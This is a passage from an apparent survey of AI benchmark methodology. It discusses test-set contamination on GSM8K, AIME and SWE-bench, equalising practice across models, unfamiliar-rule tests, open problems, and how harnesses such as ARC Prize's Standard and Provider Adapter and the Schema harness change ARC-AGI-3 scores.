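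Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The scores of the leading models of the time barely dropped. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). Even the models with large drops could do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

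*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorisation is only one explanation for such a drop. The new problems might be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or the models might have adapted to GSM8K's phrasing. Human solving times make a difference in difficulty less likely, since people found the new problems slightly easier if anything, but adaptation to the phrasing is harder to rule out.

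*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the method and applied it to much harder problems. A language model turns each original problem into a short program with three parts: a question with gaps, a generator that fills the gaps with suitable values, and a routine that works out the answer. If Alice has 5 apples and gives away 2 in the original, the program can replace the 5 with any number below 100 and the 2 with any number smaller than the new starting number. The program must also return the original answer when given the original numbers. Experts accepted all 220 of the new competition problems they checked.

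Cheng and colleagues tested 16 late-2025 models on problems from the AIME, a competition for American high-school students, and on two comparison sets.

| Source | Original problems | New versions | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
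| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

Changing the numbers in a hard problem can make it harder, so Beyond-AIME serves as a control. Its problems are at least as difficult as the AIME's but far fewer people use them, and changing their numbers barely made them harder. On the AIME, scores dropped twice as much on new versions of the 2024 problems as on new versions of the 2025 problems, and the 2024 problems had been public for a year longer. The 2024 drop was still about twice as large when two other language models wrote the new versions.

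GSM8K has circulated more widely than any of the other sets, yet its scores did not fall. The models may still have seen it, because a copied item inflates a score only if the model could not have solved it anyway, and these models can solve almost any primary-school problem. The same ability probably explains why the leading models of 2024 did so well on GSM1k.

The published margins of error for the AIME result reflect how much the drop varies among models but not how much it varies among problems, which is a weakness because there were only 30 original problems for each year. If a few of them happened to have unusually convenient numbers, all 16 models' scores would drop together.

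*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found similar evidence using an unrelated method. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and one scored about 40% higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

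Familiar problems also distort rankings. On the new versions of the 2024 problems, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average drop. These drops may understate how much exposure to the originals helped the models, because a new version keeps the original calculation. Balunovic and colleagues object that a model that remembers the method can use it again with different numbers.

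Evaluators prefer to test models on new competitions, within hours or days of the event, before any developer can train on the problems. This is probably the best way to avoid testing models on problems they were trained on. However, few competitions are hard enough, each has only a few dozen problems, and organisers sometimes reuse ideas. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 online in a similar form, though most were easy.

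### Signs of exposure in a model's own answers

An evaluator can also try to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model has to fix a real bug in open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model could recite the human programmer's fix or details of the task description verbatim for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID.

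GPT-5 had access to the correct fix while it questioned the models, so it could have revealed the answer to them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this and then read the strongest examples. The recitations are therefore good evidence that the models had been trained on those tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. A model that cannot recite a task may also have learned from it.

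Another OpenAI finding shows more directly how exposure can help. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, some because their hidden tests required details missing from the task description. One task required a setting called `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that such a setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, apparently from the release notes. It could have learned this without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other developers do the same.

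ARC Prize noticed a subtler sign when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles. The prompt gave the grids as digits, without naming the test or saying which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the colour code ARC uses. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. It is hard to think of another explanation, since nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta.

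The public and private puzzles use the same colour code, so the model's use of it doesn't show that the model was trained on any private puzzle. It is consistent with ARC Prize's suspicion that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of generated puzzles of this type, but it could also result from training data that merely included the public puzzles and some discussion of them.

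### Giving every model the same practice

Developers often train openly on the type of task a benchmark tests. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training data, after checking that the test problems were not among them. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's GSM8K score as falling between that of a model new to the test and that of a model tuned for it. Developers can also adapt to a benchmark without training on it. Bean and colleagues note that when researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, the methods gradually come to suit it.

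Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that nobody can prevent training on the test task and that evaluators should equalise it across models. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and described the results with the equation

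accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the amount at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same amount of computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

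The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead nearly disappeared on both tests. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings (21 at most) and 4.8 places in the MMLU rankings (16 at most).

A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had merely memorised the answers. Evaluators commonly pose multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. They either list the options and ask for a letter, or leave the options out and measure which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. On MMLU, the newer models led only when the options were listed. Two other benchmarks normally use the second method, and the newer models had no lead on them until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Memorised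 answers should have helped with either method, so the newer models had mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

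A single general factor accounted for 70% of the variation in benchmark scores before the practice and 86% afterwards, so some of what looked like separate abilities was probably a difference in preparation. This factor rises with pretraining compute, so it may largely reflect the models' size and the amount of text they were trained on.

The result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had gone wrong, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. Many benchmarks no longer come with practice material, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models, so evaluators cannot easily use the method on the systems that people most want to compare.

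The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. In their own method, the model first practises on a single example with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without the answers, and is rewarded whenever it gives its most frequent answer. The choice of the first example changed the score by less than a point.

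They used it to compare a Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, these versions led the original by 27 points on average. After every model had practised, the lead almost disappeared. One exception, a version trained on the output of a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel's result doesn't quite establish their suggestion that many reported gains in reasoning are only gains in familiarity with the task. The original model practiced through a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is how developers had made several of the improved versions, so it is not surprising that it caught up. The experiment does show that the original model needed very little practice to reach the same level, and no new answers beyond the first. An evaluator interested in what a model could do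 after some preparation would rate the original and improved versions about equally, but someone who wants to use one today should choose the version that already does better.

It also matters how far the benefit of practice extends. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalization. The flat result is weak evidence for that, because Olmo 3 got only 28% of the detective puzzles right, and guessing would give about 24%. The puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

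### Unfamiliar rules, languages and dates

Giving models equal practice does not even out differences in their general knowledge, which for some purposes are the most important differences between them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's models reason well only in fields that they know a lot about and in which a computer can check their answers during training, whereas human reasoning is not limited by domain knowledge. This contrast is too sharp, since most chess masters reason much better about chess than about chemistry. But evaluators still need a way to tell how much a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge.

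Evaluators can test whether a model is relying on memorised answers by changing a rule in a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models tasks with one altered condition, such as addition in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 27 + 36 is 64, because 7 and 6 make one nine with 4 left over. The steps are the same as in ordinary addition, but memorised sums give the wrong answer. The researchers checked separately that the models had understood the new condition. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the ordinary ones.

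Those models are now old, but testing newer models this way has the same problem. People also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, yet nobody concludes that they cannot reason about addition. A drop in performance shows that a skill depends partly on habit. To show that the model has no general method, an evaluator would need to examine its errors, for instance to see whether the wrong answers are the ones base 10 would give.

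*LINGOLY-TOO* (2025) tests models on disguised puzzles from linguistics competitions. Each puzzle gives a few sentences in a little-known language with their translations and asks the solver to work out the grammar. Because a model may already know something about the language, the researchers replace the letters in the puzzle in a way that hides the words but keeps the patterns needed to solve it. Models scored lower on the disguised versions. Some of the drop may be unrelated to knowledge, because language models read text in fragments learned from ordinary spelling, and strange spellings break words into awkward pieces.

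Evaluators can test models on a language with almost no written material without disguising it, because the training data can have contained only a little of it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and some translated sentences. The models learned to translate to some extent, but not as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences and very little from the grammatical explanations. So the models had learned something new from the prompt, but mostly by imitating examples, which is a narrower ability than learning from a textbook.

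Evaluators can also limit a model's knowledge by date. Developers of "vintage" models, such as talkie, train them only on text from before a chosen year. If a model that has read nothing modern can write a short computer program after seeing a few examples, it must have learned how from the examples. The method depends on keeping later text out, which is difficult because a scanned Victorian novel may include a modern introduction or have the wrong date. If the model fails, the result is also hard to interpret, since there is much less old text than new and the model may be weak for that reason alone.

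Most models have a cut-off date for their training data, and evaluators often compare their results on material from before and after it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three leading models of the time wrote worse proofs for competition problems released after their cut-off dates. The models may have seen the older problems in training, or the newer problems may have been harder. Comparing the models with human contestants, as *MathArena* does, would help distinguish these explanations.

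### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to copy, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mentions as an advantage of a benchmark made of open scientific questions. Such questions also protect against a newer kind of leak, in which a system with internet access finds the answers online during the test.

The difficulty is marking the answers. *FrontierCS* (2025) uses 156 computer-science problems for which a program can measure how good a solution is, even though nobody knows the best possible one. Many are versions of problems for which computer scientists know no fast exact method. A system gets partial credit for a reasonable solution and more for a better one. In mathematics, experts can check a proof, or a computer can if the proof is in a suitable formal language.

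Until recently, few systems could solve enough open problems to make such problems a useful test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all from an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

The release includes the number of attempts, which makes it more informative than a list of successes. The rate is about 9%, although this includes partial progress and depends on which problems OpenAI chose. The single prompts also leave little room for a mathematician to steer the model towards a solution, so people probably contributed little to most of the individual results beyond choosing the problem.

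The results are also unusually strong evidence of developer-aware generalization. Developers who prepare a model for ARC puzzles know roughly what the hidden puzzles look like and can solve such puzzles themselves, but OpenAI's developers could not have built in solutions that nobody had. Specialists may have overlooked papers that solved a few of the problems, but this would not easily explain hundreds of results.

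None of this removes the other two kinds of exposure. OpenAI could train the model on any number of solved problems, and the model could draw on published mathematics, including partial results on the problems it received. A count of solved problems also does not distinguish between those that needed a completely new idea and those that only needed someone to combine two existing ideas that few people know.

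The best-documented case of an AI result built on earlier work is a proof that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. The AI proof establishes that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. In their assessment, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the proof relies on earlier human work that had not received proper credit.

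Under Chollet's formula, whatever the model already knew of that work counts as priors and lowers the measure of intelligence that the proof supports. But specialists had access to the same work and had not found a proof, so the remaining step was evidently hard. Human mathematicians build on their predecessors too, and nobody takes this as a sign that they lack ability. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that the system can do mathematics at the highest level when it has the literature to draw on. It is much weaker evidence about how the system would do in a field where people had not yet done the preliminary work. In principle, an evaluator could test this by training a similar model only on mathematics from before the key papers and giving it the same problem, but that would be a very expensive way to answer one question.

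## Separating the model from its harness and its developers' effort

Developers can also raise a score through the harness, the software around the model, and a badly designed harness can lower it. Suppose a model has to find its way through a maze. If the harness includes a route-finding program, success is weak evidence that the model can navigate. But even a model that navigates very well will go in circles if the harness deletes its location history every ten steps.

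Both problems came up in a 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. A score of 100% roughly means that a system matched the efficiency of successful human players.

### Why ARC Prize barred harnesses

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize limited its official leaderboard to models without a harness. It gave each model the grid as text and no tools, and told it in a short prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. This setup is itself a very simple harness in the ordinary sense, and ARC Prize now calls it the Standard harness.

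*ARC-AGI-3* says the test is meant to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence used to build a system for it. A developer who knows the public games can write strategies for them into a harness, or just choose tools that suit games of this kind. Either would raise the score without helping the model with anything else. ARC Prize wanted each model to start with no knowledge of the games, like a person walking into its testing centre. This applies developer-aware generalization to the harness, because the people who write it are developers too.

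ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids well enough, and that harnesses do not carry over from games their builders have seen to games they have not. The 97.1% score supports the first conclusion. The example is weak evidence for the second, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers targeted. It shows that a harness can greatly improve the result on one untargeted game and do nothing for another.

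Opus 4.6 may have scored 97.1% because the harness contained the insight that TR87 requires, or because the harness removed an obstacle that kept the model from using an ability it already had. The score would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to look at what the harness contains.

ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for systems with harnesses, and expected that the best general ideas from them would end up in the models themselves. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into o1. An ability that now depends on a harness may therefore become part of the model later.

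### OpenAI's objection

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI was puzzled, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, leaving the model its past moves and its brief notes on them but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame of a game has 64 × 64 cells, or 4,096 characters at one per cell, so the conversation could hold at most about 40 frames, while a long game can take several times as many moves.

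OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaces old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

This is good evidence that the official score understated what the model could do. Neither setting contains information about the games, so the extra 25 points cannot come from a strategy that humans supplied. But OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, and it had an obvious interest in the result.

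The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. These scores do not establish which model was better, because OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games and the official leaderboard uses only private ones.

Chollet replied that harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format were still not allowed. He accepted general settings that the provider had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

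His rule sensibly depends on why someone built a feature, since a feature that predates the test can't contain a solution to it. But some cases are still hard, such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding agents. These are also general products, but they let a model write programs and keep files, which the human testers could not do.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness on the 55 semi-private games. The Standard harness kept only the model's visible replies, including any notes it wrote there. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning and used compaction. The table gives the scores and rounded costs that ARC Prize reported for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

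| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

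Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness results in the bottom two rows look odd because the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it finished a level in slightly under half as many actions as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to separate people from machines for longer, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

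ARC Prize now reports scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It argues that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and all the information it needs, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

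OpenAI argues that equal treatment can still be unfair. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions that never occur in ordinary use. Human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. However, a model that could adapt to anything would learn to write better notes, and some models do.

The two scores are best read as measuring different abilities. To succeed with the Standard harness, a model must discover the rules and decide what to write down for later. The Provider Adapter removes most of the need to decide what to write down. The 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is therefore better evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, though neither score shows how many similar games were in the model's training data.

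Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is fair, but the article's title overstates the harness's role. Even with the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, and the newer model must account for most of that increase. Some of it may be due to a change in the prompt. In April the prompt said only that the reply would carry over, but by late September it invited the model to include anything it wanted to remember.

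The gap remained at the end of the year, and the choice of harness determined which company came first. Faisal reports that in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with its own adapter, behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

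### Reading the failed runs again

Three months before OpenAI's objection, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the games. Both models had scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the failures to the models, which identified an action's effect but not its purpose, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished a level without working out why they had succeeded.

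The harness may explain some of these failures. GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect in one game but kept changing its classification of the game, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. ARC Prize called this a failure to compress observations into a theory, but one would also expect it if the model lost its reasoning after every move. In the same game, Opus 4.7 identified the mirrored movement by step 4 and discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then began relying on rules that did not exist. If the harness already had the limit that OpenAI described, the model had lost access to the early frames long before then.

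Other failures are hard to blame on poor memory. In a game about dipping a container in paint, Opus 4.7 had seen by step 6 that one key rotated the container and another dipped it. Both observations were still in view, but it never combined them into a plan. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. It remembered this belief in the second level and got stuck because of it.

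ARC Prize's reading was therefore partly right, but the recordings could not show how much of the trouble came from the harness. To find out, someone had to run the same model on the same games with a different harness. OpenAI later made this kind of comparison with a newer model.

### Harnesses that supply a method

Compaction and retained reasoning stop a model from losing what it has learned, while other harnesses give it a way to learn. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes the model work somewhat like a scientist.

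The model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame from the current state and the chosen action. The harness checks the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions, and the model revises the program until it fits. The model can then use the program to search for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, without taking any actions in the real game. When the model plays the sequence, the harness compares each new frame with the prediction and cancels the remaining moves at the first mismatch.

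In one public game, for example, a program predicted that a key would stay orange after a move, but the key turned blue. The harness stopped the plan and gave the model the result so it could add the missing rule.

Zeng and colleagues tested three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on the 25 public games. Scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% with the official harness and from 86.1% to 99.2% with Schema. Claude Fable 5 completed every game in fewer actions than the human baseline.

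Schema contains no rules of any particular game, so the model still has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. But humans supplied the advice to write a simulator, test it against all the evidence and search it for short solutions, and that advice is very well suited to a benchmark that counts actions. The 99.2% result is strong evidence that Fable 5 can find the rules when it has a good method, but weaker evidence that it would have thought of the method itself.

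A stronger model may need less of this help. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, with a sandbox for running code and a searchable record of the game it was playing. For one maze game, the model designed and wrote its own route-finder, then added programs to handle combat, deal with guards on patrol, and check its predictions against what happened. It also scored 99.9% without any of these programs.

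Frieder's entry in the 2026 competition uses a looser method. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. These files remain available when the conversation becomes too long. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card.

Frieder worked on much more than the method. For example, Frieder changed the software so that it had less text to reprocess after each action. This added no knowledge of the games, but it meant the system could do more reasoning within the competition's nine-hour limit. After six hours, one of the final submissions also switched to a version of the model that had received further reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The score is a fair measure of the whole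 system but a poor guide to the open model's own ability.

### Removing one part at a time

The most direct way to learn what a harness contributes is to remove parts of it and test again, which researchers call ablation. Zeng and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | |
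| No check of the program against past moves | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| Theory written in prose, not as a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
| No check of predictions during a plan | 52.4% | 20.5 |

The recordings help explain the losses. On one level, the complete version needed 65 actions and the version without search needed 233. The latter's program had correctly predicted every move up to that point, but the model had to work out its routes itself. On another level, the version without checks during a plan continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

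The parts depend on each other, so the sum of the losses, 58.9 points, doesn't imply that the model would score 14% without any of these parts. For example, a search inside a wrong program finds useless plans, so some of the benefit of searching is also a benefit of checking the program first.

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores under ARC Prize's two harnesses differed by 63 points on the four games used in the paper. The harnesses differ in three ways. The Standard harness drops old turns, invites the model to take notes and discards its reasoning. The Provider Adapter summarises old turns, doesn't invite the model to take notes and sends its reasoning back to it.

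| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Reasoning sent back | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 0% (Standard harness) |
| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 100% (Provider Adapter) |

When the model isn't invited to take notes, sending its reasoning back accounts for 57% of the gap. But a model that takes notes scores within 14% of the Provider Adapter even without getting its reasoning back. Notes and retained reasoning evidently serve much the same purpose, so the value of either depends on whether the other is present. An evaluator who removed them in only one order would get a misleading answer.

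These figures come from one run per combination of harness and game, so they could easily change if the experiment were rerun. Noise is a common problem with such experiments. Lencevicius mentions a competitor who added one layer at a time to a popular ARC-AGI-3 harness and found that almost none of the layers improved the score by more than chance.

His larger experiment used simple artificial tasks in which a model had to remember a fact and choose it later from ten options. With the full history, GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was right in 15, about what guessing would produce. If the model could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern.

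This explains why a crude harness can be harmless on one benchmark and disastrous on another. A coding agent that forgets what is in a file can open it again, but an ARC-AGI-3 player that forgets the purpose of a key has to use more actions to repeat the experiment that revealed it.

### Building on some tasks and testing on others

Ablation shows which parts of a harness affect performance, but not whether those parts contain knowledge of the test. To check for such knowledge, an evaluator can let developers build the harness on some tasks and then test it on tasks they have not seen. ARC Prize did this, using three games as the tasks developers could build on. A harness that only adds solutions to those games will do no better than a plain one on the unseen tasks.

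The competition was a larger version of this check, because teams could study the public games but the official ranking used private games with different mechanics. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. This is strong evidence against ARC Prize's claim in March that gains from a harness do not carry over to unseen games, although the teams also improved their models. The score may still partly reflect knowledge of ARC-AGI-3 games in general, which could help on all the private games.

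Only a different benchmark can test for that. Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema on DiG-bench, a set of games in which the player discovers hidden rules about short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. A trick that worked only on coloured grids would not help there. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema.

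They also used MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms in which the player collects gems. After 20,673 actions, GPT-6 Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. In one room, the model learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it, and about 25,000 actions later the model used that rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze.

Schema's method therefore works across worlds with fixed rules that a program can imitate. All three benchmarks use such worlds, so their results give little reason to expect the same improvement in a negotiation or a biology laboratory, where nobody can write a short program that predicts what happens next.

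### Crossing models with harnesses

An evaluator who runs several models in several harnesses can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each. The usual method writes the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

Y<sub>mh</sub> = μ + M<sub>m</sub> + H<sub>h</sub> + I<sub>mh</sub>

Here μ is the average of all the scores. M<sub>m</sub> is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and H<sub>h</sub> is the same difference for the harness. The interaction, I<sub>mh</sub>, is whatever remains, such as the benefit of a harness that suits one model especially well.

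In Zeng and colleagues' tests on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, the coding harness was Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.7 |

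The eight scores average 74.7%. Opus 4.8's scores average 8.95 points below that, and scores in the coding harnesses average 18.75 points below it. Together these differences predict 47.0% for Opus 4.8 in its coding harness. The actual score was 45.4%, so the interaction between model and harness is −1.6 points. Summing the squares of each type of effect over the eight scores attributes 91% of the variation to the harness, 8% to the model and 1% to the interaction.

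Such percentages depend on which models and harnesses are in the table, so these don't show that harnesses matter ten times as much as models. The four rows are all strong systems with similar scores. If the table also had a weak model that scored 1% in both harnesses, the harness's share would drop to 19% and the model's would rise to 76%, although nothing about Schema had changed. An evaluator should therefore report the gains in points as well.

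The interaction is often the most useful part. It is tiny here, so Schema helps all four systems by similar amounts and hardly affects their order. Gains varied more in the December results, where moving from the Standard harness to an adapter added 47.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only about 16.5 for Fable 5.2, if its higher score came from an adapter. Part of this difference arises because no score can exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 81.2% has less room to improve. With only one score in each cell, evaluators also cannot distinguish a real interaction from luck, so they need repeated runs.

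### Holding the harness fixed

A simpler approach is to give every model the same harness, so that only the models differ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) does this for scientific judgement. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws the conclusions, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer.

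Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This is strong evidence that the model is good at choosing experiments, because beating the best attempt is much harder than beating the average. The result does not show how well the model would do if it also had to write and debug the code.

A fixed harness can still favour some models. ARC Prize's Standard harness was the same for every model, yet the gains from replacing it differed greatly between models. In *TasteVal*, a coding agent that needs very detailed instructions would penalise a model that writes brief ones. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the comparison with a different fixed agent and seeing whether the ranking changes.

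Holding the harness fixed is harder when agents rewrite it as they work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examines this with VISTA, a harness for ARC-AGI-3 whose memory the agent can revise between attempts. An agent that plays again with a revised harness has also had more attempts and more computing time, either of which could raise its score. The researchers therefore compared a version that made repeated attempts with a frozen harness, one that could revise its memory, and one that could also change its skills and tools. They found clear benefits from letting the harness evolve. These revisions should be credited to the model, but people designed the process that lets it make them.

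### Improvements as extra training compute

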